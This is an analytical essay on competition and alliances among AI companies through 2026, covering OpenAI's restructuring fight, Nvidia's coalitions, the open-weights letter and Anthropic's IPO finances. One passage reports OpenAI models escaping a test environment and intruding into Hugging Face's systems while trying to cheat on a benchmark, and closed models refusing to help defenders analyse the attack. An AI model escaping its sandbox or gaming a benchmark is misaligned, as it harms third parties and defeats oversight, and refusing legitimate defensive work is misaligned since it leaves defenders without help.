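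Llama probably made it somewhat harder for OpenAI to charge high prices. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $2.50 for GPT-4o by August 2024. But chips and training methods were also improving, and Google and Anthropic were competing on price, so free models may explain only a small part of the fall.

Few businesses switched to Llama. Menlo Ventures estimated that open models' share of business use fell from 19% to 11% between 2024 and 2025, partly because Llama 4 disappointed developers. Llama also doesn't meet the first condition for balancing, because Meta alone built it, paid for it and decided when to release it. Microsoft was hedging when it hosted Llama, since it still earned far more from OpenAI's models.

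### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

Since 2019 OpenAI had run its business through a subsidiary that its nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' profits. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a more conventional company. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, promised tens of billions of dollars that depended on the change, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. If competitors blocked the restructuring, OpenAI would lose the money it needed to stay ahead.

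Musk founded a competing lab, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its original mission. In December 2024 Meta wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Meta argued that founders would otherwise collect tax-deductible donations as nonprofits and turn them into private profit once they had something to sell. It also supported Musk's claim to represent the public interest in court. Of all the campaigns against OpenAI before 2026, this came closest to balancing, because two competitors wanted the same outcome and one publicly backed the other.

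Musk tried to take the partnership further. On 3 February 2025 he texted Zuckerberg asking whether he would join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property, according to court documents described in Fortune (2026). A week later Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets and set a deadline of 10 May (Mathews, 2025, *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI*). Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the offer or took part in the bid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Tried to Enlist Zuckerberg to Help Finance OpenAI Bid* (2025).

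OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer, and the company called it a "sham bid" meant to hinder its fundraising, Fortune (2025) reported. Altman said Musk was "probably just trying to slow us down", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Asked Mark Zuckerberg to Join OpenAI Buying Bid*. Even a failed bid could do that, because OpenAI's nonprofit had to receive fair value for anything it gave up, and a public offer of $97.4 billion made a lower figure harder to justify. Musk's lawyer later wrote that Musk didn't want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That suggests Musk mainly wanted to stop the restructuring or make it more expensive, an example of raising a rival's costs. Meta stood to benefit from any delay without contributing to the bid.

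Charities, labour groups and former OpenAI employees also opposed the plan. Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit but continued his own review. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control, and in October it completed a revised restructuring on terms negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion. The attorneys general and the charities probably influenced the terms more than Meta or Musk did, because the attorneys general had the legal power to block the plan and the charities were not competing with OpenAI.

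OpenAI spent time and money on the legal dispute and lost some freedom over how to organise itself. The dispute did not cut off the company's funding, and investors raised their valuation of OpenAI from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later.

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. After two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict on 18 May and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the allegations, as The Decoder (2026) noted, and Musk announced an appeal. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that it needed the restructuring to compete with Google DeepMind, which its founders had feared as a rival in 2015. The verdict made it easier for OpenAI to sell shares to the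 public, according to Fortune (2026).

In a separate case, xAI sued on its own, claiming that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets, so this was not an alliance either. A judge dismissed the claim, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

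### Microsoft and Nvidia invest in Anthropic

On 18 November 2025 two of OpenAI's most important partners agreed to finance its closest business competitor. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing on Azure and to contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity, as Anthropic (2025) announced. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

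Nvidia also agreed to help Anthropic's models run efficiently on its chips and to adapt future chips to suit them. Anthropic initially committed to up to a gigawatt of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, according to Microsoft. Microsoft would keep offering Claude in Copilot, its family of AI assistants, and business customers could now buy Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service, which made it the only frontier model on all three of the largest clouds. The investment valued Anthropic at $350 billion, up from $183 billion two months earlier, according to The AI Track's *Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic Announce $30B Compute Deal and Strategic Alliance*.

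Microsoft and Nvidia had far more at stake in OpenAI than in Anthropic, so their support for Anthropic is weak evidence of balancing against OpenAI. It resembles balancing in that the two companies acted together and Anthropic gained money, chips and access to Azure customers who might otherwise have bought OpenAI's models.

| Company | Ties to OpenAI in November 2025 | New ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
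| Microsoft | Stake of about 27%; OpenAI had committed to buy $250bn of Azure services | Investment of up to $5bn; $30bn of Azure purchases |
| Nvidia | Planned investment of up to $100bn; OpenAI to buy at least 10 gigawatts of chip capacity | Investment of up to $10bn; up to 1 gigawatt of chip capacity |

Microsoft would have borne more than a quarter of any fall in OpenAI's value, so it had little reason to want OpenAI to fail. Its deal with Anthropic was a hedge. Weeks earlier, Microsoft and OpenAI had revised their contract, and OpenAI had then signed a cloud deal with Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia*. Once its largest AI customer could buy computing elsewhere, Microsoft needed other customers for its data centres and other models for its products. Anthropic promised to buy six dollars of Azure services for each dollar Microsoft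 might invest.

For Nvidia, the deal was mainly a way to sell chips. Anthropic had relied heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google, both of which had already invested in it, so Nvidia was competing with them for Anthropic's business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors a few months earlier that the company supplied about $35 billion of the equipment in a one-gigawatt data centre. At that price, a $10 billion investment could bring in more than three times as much revenue, though some of the chips may be those Microsoft buys for Azure.

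Nvidia had made similar arrangements with other customers, including OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. Goldman (2025), in *The 'loopification' of AI is making me dizzy*, warned that such circular deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is. AMD similarly offered OpenAI, its customer, the option to buy up to 10% of AMD. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of the Anthropic deal that the companies would increasingly be "customers of each other".

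Anthropic trailed OpenAI in revenue and valuation, so by those measures Microsoft and Nvidia were funding a follower. But Anthropic already led in metered business spending, and by that measure they were bandwagoning, or backing the leader.

### Why OpenAI lost ground

Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, but Ramp's payment data later showed Anthropic ahead too.

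Almost all of that shift happened before Microsoft and Nvidia invested in Anthropic. The AI Alliance and Llama can't have caused it, because businesses used open models less in 2025 than in 2024. Customers moved from one closed model to another, mostly because the new one performed better. Programmers especially preferred Claude from mid-2024. Even Huang said that Nvidia's engineers "love Claude Code", Anthropic's programming tool. Google caught up by using its own chips, models and products. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI to improve ChatGPT.

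Anthropic could not have served its new customers without computing power from much larger companies, which is the best argument for joint action. But that support can't explain why customers chose Claude. Meta and xAI, which had done the most to obstruct OpenAI, also had enormous computing power and money, yet neither won a large share of business spending. The customers OpenAI lost went mainly to Anthropic and Google, which had stayed out of both the AI Alliance and the campaign against the restructuring.

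## Did rivals combine against Anthropic in 2026?

Four months after agreeing to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Nvidia recruited eight smaller companies to help it build open models. In July, Nvidia and Microsoft led a campaign for open models that Anthropic declined to join. In November, a different set of critics called Anthropic unsafe the day before its shares began trading. Anthropic's share of business spending on models still rose over the year, and some of the companies that campaigned for open models sided with it on other issues.

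### Nvidia's coalition of model makers

NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March. The members were Mistral AI of France, Sarvam of India, the image-model company Black Forest Labs, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab, the AI search company Perplexity, the coding-assistant company Cursor, and LangChain, whose software helps developers build agents. None of the eight had revenue close to Anthropic's.

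Nvidia and Mistral planned to train a base model together on Nvidia's cloud. The other members could contribute data, tests and specialist knowledge for the later stages of training. Nvidia would then release the weights and base its Nemotron 4 family on them, while the members kept selling their own products. In the contest models, most alliances are unprofitable because the members fight over the prize. Companies that share an input but keep their own revenue avoid that fight. Cursor has an obvious reason to take part, because it buys access to Claude and also competes with Claude Code. A good free model would lower its costs and make it less dependent on a competitor.

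The coalition has not yet released a model. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that Nemotron 4 Super, the first model in its family, would arrive in early 2027 and that cybersecurity companies had joined the coalition. Meanwhile, Nvidia has released Nemotron 3 Ultra on its own. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the best open models for building agents had recently come from China and that Ultra put an American model back among them.

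Nvidia seems to have the same competitors in mind for its next model family. People working on the project described a trillion-parameter model meant to challenge the top open models worldwide, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). It would compete more directly with Kimi than with Claude. The coalition is joint action, but it hasn't yet taken a customer from Anthropic, which led only in metered business spending when the coalition formed.

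### The open-weights letter

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and news outlets soon reported that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. On 24 July, four days after those reports, Jensen Huang shared an open letter with 25 corporate signatories in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, AMD, Meta, SpaceX and five of the eight original members of the Nemotron Coalition.

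Most reports credited Huang with leading the effort, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credited Microsoft with shepherding it. Microsoft hosts the text.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asked policymakers to increase computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest public money in shared datasets and testing tools, avoid "premature restrictions on open models", and take care not to treat all distillation as theft. Its signatories argued that open models keep prices down and protect customers from depending on one supplier. They acknowledged that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but thought defenders would gain more from access than attackers would.

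The letter's signatories didn't name Anthropic. Their warning about leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers" applies just as well to OpenAI and Google, which both signed. OpenAI had little to lose by signing, which helps explain why it did. It had released its own open-weight models in 2025, the letter committed it to nothing, and signing let it avoid the criticism that Anthropic then faced.

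The letter is better described as joint lobbying than as a move against the leader. It came from companies that buy, host or benefit from cheap models, and two closed labs joined late. It left Anthropic facing the same competition as before. If officials would otherwise have banned Chinese models, Anthropic lost some protection, but so did OpenAI and Google.

American businesses were still buying Kimi in September, so the signatories had at least not lost by then. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, already publicly championed open models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, while other officials accused Chinese labs of copying American ones.

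### A security alliance without the largest labs

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, three days after the letter. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 founding members, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Salesforce, SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines Lab. They planned to share open tools for protecting software and AI agents and asked governments to treat open models as an aid to defence.

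Their main example was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Earlier that month, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but these refused, apparently because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. The incident is a good argument for security teams having a capable model they control, but an odd basis for a campaign against Anthropic, since the attacking models were OpenAI's.

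Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent from the alliance at the start (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*). Meta was absent too, although it had been among the first to sign the letter. Membership passed 120 within about a week, and Amazon had joined by late October. At that time, Nvidia's list still did not include Google, OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic, though it did include Wiz, a security company that Google acquired.

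The absentees may have seen little need for a second group. Google had organised the Coalition for Secure AI two years earlier, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia among the founders, according to Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* (2024). That coalition also works on shared security standards.

The new alliance has produced some code and one substantial proposal. Nvidia published a framework for testing and auditing agents, and Microsoft offered a system in which several agents look for exploitable bugs and debate whether the bugs are real. SpaceXAI released the code of its coding agent and said it planned to release Grok's weights. Other contributions, such as Hugging Face's safe file format for model weights, existed before the alliance.

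The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed a confidential channel through which companies would report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance would analyse each report, warn the organisations affected and turn repeated failures into recommended controls. It published the plan for comment in August, and its *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents the plan as a request for comments. A company could adopt all of this and keep paying for Claude, so the alliance doesn't seem to have taken anything from Anthropic.

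### Complaints from start-ups and software companies

Some of the hostility in July came from people who depended on Anthropic. The Hindustan Times article *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* (2026) described growing distrust among start-up founders and researchers over the company's competitive tactics, its guardrails and its lack of support for open models.

Two earlier disputes help explain the complaint about tactics. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced Claude access for Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was then trying to buy. In January 2026 it stopped people from using their Claude subscriptions with OpenCode, a free alternative to Claude Code. OpenCode signed the July letter, and so did Cognition, which now owns Windsurf. Anthropic had ordinary commercial reasons in both cases. It didn't want to supply OpenAI through a subsidiary, and a flat-price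 subscription can lose money when outside software uses it heavily. But a start-up that builds on Claude could reasonably conclude that Anthropic might cut it off too.

Larger software companies worried instead that Anthropic would sell directly to their customers. The newsletter article *Why Nvidia and Microsoft hate Anthropic* argues that each licence for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, shrinks the potential market for Microsoft's Copilot. It also describes a series of posts in which Satya Nadella urged businesses to protect their data by adapting open models instead of relying on frontier labs. That advice may be sound for some companies, but it would also send them to Microsoft's cloud, where they could become just as dependent on Microsoft.

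Anthropic's customers had also just learned that they could lose access to a closed model for political reasons. When the White House flagged a security vulnerability in the summer, Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government responded with export controls that took Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. Businesses that lost Fable had a reason to want a model they could run themselves, whatever they thought of Anthropic.

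None of this amounts to an alliance. The founders complained separately, and many presumably went on buying Claude, as Gateway went on buying Windows.

### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He conceded that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, but said it would do nothing about the dangers that most concerned the company.

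Amodei thinks the greatest of those dangers is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army, so stopping American firms from downloading its models would not prevent this. The other danger is misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open models may be riskier here because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them, but a ban that applies only to legitimate American businesses is unlikely to stop a terrorist.

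Amodei proposed three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese labs get better models out of a limited number of chips.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should pass mandatory safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

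Amodei agreed with the signatories that open models widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. They disagreed mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Amodei wanted testing to settle the question. The letter's best evidence came from cybersecurity, where a defender can often install a fix within days, so each side could be right about the field it had in mind.

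Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei's denial that he supports a ban doesn't fully answer that charge, because all three of his measures would also help Anthropic commercially. Moonshot would have fewer chips and less to learn from Claude, and an open developer might fail a test that a closed one could pass by adding guardrails. But Amodei had set out the same concerns in an essay six months earlier, before Kimi K3 existed, and mandatory tests would delay Anthropic's models too.

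The argument continued in August, when Amodei wrote a long post on X. Fortune (2026) reported that he called regulating AI or distributing it widely a false choice, and admitted that the company had a trust problem. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the promised benefits. Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues, and would handicap the country against China. Fortune (2026) defended Amodei on this point, noting that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

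Other defenders thought Anthropic's isolation and its success had the same source. Constantin (2026) argued this in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, published two days after Amodei's first post and following an Axios report that attributed the company's lead to its caution and refusal to bend. Both pieces were written while Anthropic was winning, and the same behaviour might have been called stubborn if the company had been losing customers.

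### The November statement

The criticism of 18 November came from a different source, the "MisAnthropic" statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Its signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They objected that it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

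The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. They released the statement a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, so they presumably wanted investors to notice. The shares still rose 17% on the first day.

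Unlike the July letter, this was a public campaign against Anthropic by name. But individuals signed it, and its success would not obviously help any competitor, since OpenAI and Google are also racing. The safety researchers' central complaint was that Anthropic was too eager to build AI. Sacks and the open-model companies made nearly the opposite complaint, that it was too eager to restrict AI, so Anthropic would struggle to satisfy one group without annoying the other.

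### Who sided with Anthropic on other issues

In April, OpenAI and Google were working with Anthropic against Chinese labs, sharing information to detect distillation that broke their terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023 and which Amazon and Meta later joined. Chinese state media called the effort a sign of American anxiety about China's progress, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026).

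OpenAI and Google then signed a letter in July that defended distillation as a common and useful technique. The two positions are compatible, because the signatories distinguished ordinary distillation from unlawful efforts to copy closed models, and Amodei endorsed that part of the letter. Anthropic was still open to criticism over copying, and its critics pointed out that it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

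Companies divided differently over Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after they disagreed over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. But when Anthropic sued in March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting it, and so did Microsoft. The employees spoke for themselves, so their brief is evidence of opinion inside the labs but little evidence of company strategy. Microsoft's brief is stronger evidence of strategy, because the company itself backed Anthropic in court four months before shepherding the July letter.

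OpenAI and Anthropic also had a common interest in federal testing. The Trump administration planned to finish its rules for evaluating frontier models by 1 August. The Information reported that the two labs were quietly lobbying to make competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI submit their models for review too, and were warning about Chinese open models. Some of those competitors wanted officials to focus on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, since these were the most capable and so potentially the most dangerous.

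Each side's position matches its commercial interest, as the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict. Meta and SpaceXAI would benefit from a review that covered only the top two labs, while the top two would no longer be at a disadvantage if it covered every lab. Both positions also have a safety argument. Officials with few testers should probably start with the strongest models, but a rule that names particular companies would miss any other lab that catches up.

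The table shows where seven other companies stood. A dash means the company played no prominent part. Anthropic neither signed the letter nor joined the alliance.

| Issue | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Nvidia | Meta | SpaceX / SpaceXAI | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon use of Claude, February–March | Split: own contract, but some staff backed Anthropic | Some staff backed Anthropic | Backed Anthropic in court | – | – | – | – |
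| Sharing information on distillation, April | With Anthropic | With Anthropic | – | – | – | – | – |
| Scope of federal testing, July | With Anthropic | – | – | – | Target of the lobbying | Target of the lobbying | – |
| Open-weights letter, July | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, late October | Outside | Outside | Member | Founder | Outside | Member | Member |

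The sides change with the issue. OpenAI moved furthest in the shortest time. In July it was reportedly warning officials about Chinese open models, and it also signed a letter against restricting open models. It could defend both positions by opposing a ban while favouring tests, which is almost exactly what Amodei proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have differed less over policy than over whether to sign someone else's letter. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also both signed the July petition on pacing AI development.

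Nvidia comes closest to being a consistent opponent on open models, and it is also an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers.

### Why Anthropic attracted the opposition

Anthropic's strength explains little of this. IBM, Meta, AMD, Intel and Dell all signed the July letter, but they were already supporting open models in 2023, when they joined the AI Alliance and OpenAI was the leading developer. Kimi K3 and the reported plan for a ban prompted the letter, and they would probably have prompted a similar one if OpenAI had still been ahead. The Pentagon dispute also began before Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue or valuation.

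Sellers of chips and cloud services had the clearest reason to organise. Nvidia gathered the model makers and launched the security alliance, while Microsoft hosted the letter. Cheap models raise demand for what both companies sell. *Why Nvidia and Microsoft hate Anthropic* argues that bargaining power also matters, because a lab that buys enormous amounts of computing can afford to adapt its software to chips from Google, Amazon or AMD and then demand a discount from Nvidia. Ten thousand businesses running open models are each too small to do that, so Nvidia might prefer many small buyers to two large ones, even if total demand for chips stayed the same.

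That argument is plausible, but the newsletter goes too far when it divides the industry into two camps. It puts Amazon, AMD and Google on Anthropic's side and says they had not signed the letter, but all three signed it, and Amazon later joined the security alliance. The newsletter also admits that Anthropic has commercial motives. A business that is afraid to use Kimi has one less alternative to cite when negotiating its next Claude contract.

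Anthropic's policy positions best explain why critics singled it out. In July Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sold closed frontier models, and all three would have gained from a ban on cheap Chinese competitors. Google and OpenAI signed the letter and attracted much less criticism. However, Anthropic was also ahead of both by several measures, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of its views from the effect of its lead. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter". His complaint is clearer evidence because it was about Anthropic's conduct, not its market share.

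Anthropic's competition with its own customers explains some of the resentment among start-ups, and it probably made a letter about avoiding dependence on one supplier more attractive. It can't explain the whole list of signatories, which includes Comcast, Nokia and Uber. OpenAI also sells coding tools and agents that compete with its customers' products, so Anthropic isn't unusual in this respect. Some signatories had more immediate concerns. Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that a ban on Chinese models would set an awful precedent.

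Several kinds of evidence could separate these motives better:

- If another lab took the lead and the hostility moved to that lab, strength would matter more than it now seems to. If Anthropic remained the main target after falling behind, its conduct or its policies would be a better explanation.
- Anthropic could sign a similar letter or release a capable open model. If criticism over policy faded but start-ups kept complaining, competition with customers would be the likelier cause of what remained.
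- A researcher could match each signatory with a similar company that did not sign, then record whether each one sells chips or cloud services, buys Claude or competes with it. The signatures alone can't show which of these mattered, because most technology companies fit at least one description.
- Internal emails would help most, as they did in the case against Microsoft. They might show whether the organisers discussed Anthropic before 24 July or only after it declined to sign.

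On the evidence so far, chip and cloud sellers' interests explain who organised the campaigns, and Anthropic's policies explain why it stood alone. This fits Walt's balance-of-threat theory better than Waltz's balance-of-power theory. But "threat" overstates the disagreement, since many of the supposed opponents kept selling Anthropic computing power.

### Whether shares or prices moved

Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's share of businesses' metered spending rose by 15 percentage points between 2025 and September 2026. The September survey shows that the July campaign did not quickly drive away large numbers of customers. It can't rule out a delayed effect, because it came only about two months after the letter and companies can take longer than that to replace a supplier.

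Open models gained usage but not revenue. They may still have cost the closed labs a good deal in lost sales. If closed labs had supplied the 19% of tokens that businesses got from open models, at the same average price as their other tokens, their sales would have been about 23% higher (19 divided by 81). The same calculation gives 12% for a year earlier. Both figures are upper limits, because many businesses use open models for jobs they wouldn't pay closed-model prices to do.

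Nvidia and its partners account for little of that effect. Nearly all spending on open models went to Chinese models and Llama, leaving other open-model developers, including Nvidia and Mistral, with less than 0.2% of all business spending on models. The estimates may miss open models that companies run on their own machines, but the gap is too large for that to change the conclusion much.

There is less evidence on prices. OpenAI cut its prices for its own reasons, since it was losing business to Anthropic. Axios reported in late July that enterprise customers were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models despite complaints about cost. An open model can also help a customer get a private discount on Claude just by threatening to leave. Such discounts wouldn't appear in market-share figures and would show up late, if at all, in Anthropic's profit margins. Most of the threat would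 come from Kimi, whose maker, Moonshot, belonged to neither of Nvidia's groups and did not sign the letter.

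## Why do rivals also fund and supply the leader?

Google competes with Anthropic for business customers, but it also supplies Anthropic with chips and data centres, resells Claude through its cloud and owns about a seventh of the company. Amazon and Microsoft have similar ties. Anthropic told investors that all three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

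### How competitors make money from Claude

The largest gains so far have come from shares. Amazon put $18 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors compared the two companies' filings in *Adding it Up* (2026) and found that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion by the end of September. Such increases can count towards Amazon's reported profit. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic and net income of $30.25 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *$960 Billion* (2026).

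Two days before the listing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company afterwards and Google 13.7%. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on when it made them. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that the two companies' holdings were worth more than $300 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, a paper gain of roughly $260 billion.

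Amazon and Google don't get ordinary votes for the money they invest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts its "strategic business partners" mainly in a non-voting class of shares and gives the founders' company 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that contracts also limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%, but that each can waive its own limit. Amazon presumably waived its limit, since its projected stake is above 12%.

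Selling computing power is the second source of income. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) uses an amended version of the filing to list the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Zinner gives the terms for SpaceXAI.

| Supplier | Money put into Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $10bn in March 2026 and $10bn at the listing, besides earlier investments | At least $121.3bn by July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
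| Amazon | $18bn by June 2026 | At least $110.0bn by April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | Up to $5bn agreed in November 2025, plus shares at the listing | At least $44.9bn by June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceXAI | No reported stake | Up to $120.5bn by 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

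Google expects more business from Anthropic than the table shows. Anthropic estimates that it will spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on computing with Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031, though Google is only one of the providers of that capacity. Nvidia sells chips to the clouds that serve Anthropic. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) estimates that up to about $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals rely on Nvidia processors.

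Cloud companies also resell Claude. In the first nine months of 2026, 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through their marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Those sales totaled about $14.6 billion, so each percentage point of commission was worth roughly $146 million to the cloud companies. Reselling Claude can also help a cloud company with a weak model of its own keep customers who might otherwise have gone elsewhere for Claude, and keep their other software on its servers.

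### One deal as a loop of money

Amazon's 2026 agreement with Anthropic shows how these incomes can increase each other. In the second quarter, Amazon paid $10 billion in cash for non-voting shares. Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years and must pay any shortfall. Amazon books the cloud spending as revenue when it delivers the capacity. Amazon has also offered another $15 billion, which Anthropic can draw in $5 billion installments as it reaches agreed milestones for bringing Amazon computing capacity into use.

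Deals like this look as if the investor is buying its own sales. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Investments Add to Fears About Circular AI Deals* (2025) reported that worry a year earlier. Amazon's investments since 2023, including the money it has yet to invest, total $33 billion, or 30% of the $110 billion. Anthropic has to find the other 70% from customers or other investors.

In the first half of 2025 that would have been a weak reassurance, because Anthropic was spending about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, and investors had to cover the gap. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. Customers can now pay the computing bill, so the charge of circular financing was much fairer in 2025 than it is today. (Some of those customers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which use Claude themselves.)

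For Amazon, the shares have been worth more than the contract is likely to be. If Amazon kept 35% of the contract's $110 billion minimum revenue as operating profit, roughly the margin its cloud business has earned in recent years, it would make about $39 billion over the decade. Its holding had already gained $221 billion by September. But if the holding lost half its value, Amazon would have to write off $119 billion, more than the contract's entire minimum revenue. A collapse in demand for AI would probably reduce the value of the shares and the cloud payments at the same time, since the customer might run out of money.

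Anthropic gets cash and scarce computing power but takes on long-term payment obligations. It owes $69.8 billion under all its commitments in the twelve months from October 2026, against about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, by Sean's count. That looks comfortable for a year, but the minimum payments run for up to ten years, and the leading developer could change several times before they end.

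The same revaluation that raised Amazon's profits produced most of Anthropic's reported loss. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and $72.4 billion of that came from the rising value of its convertible notes and similar instruments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that this part of the loss involved no cash and that Anthropic's cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion. The two companies also disagree on the size of the gain. At the end of September, Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion.

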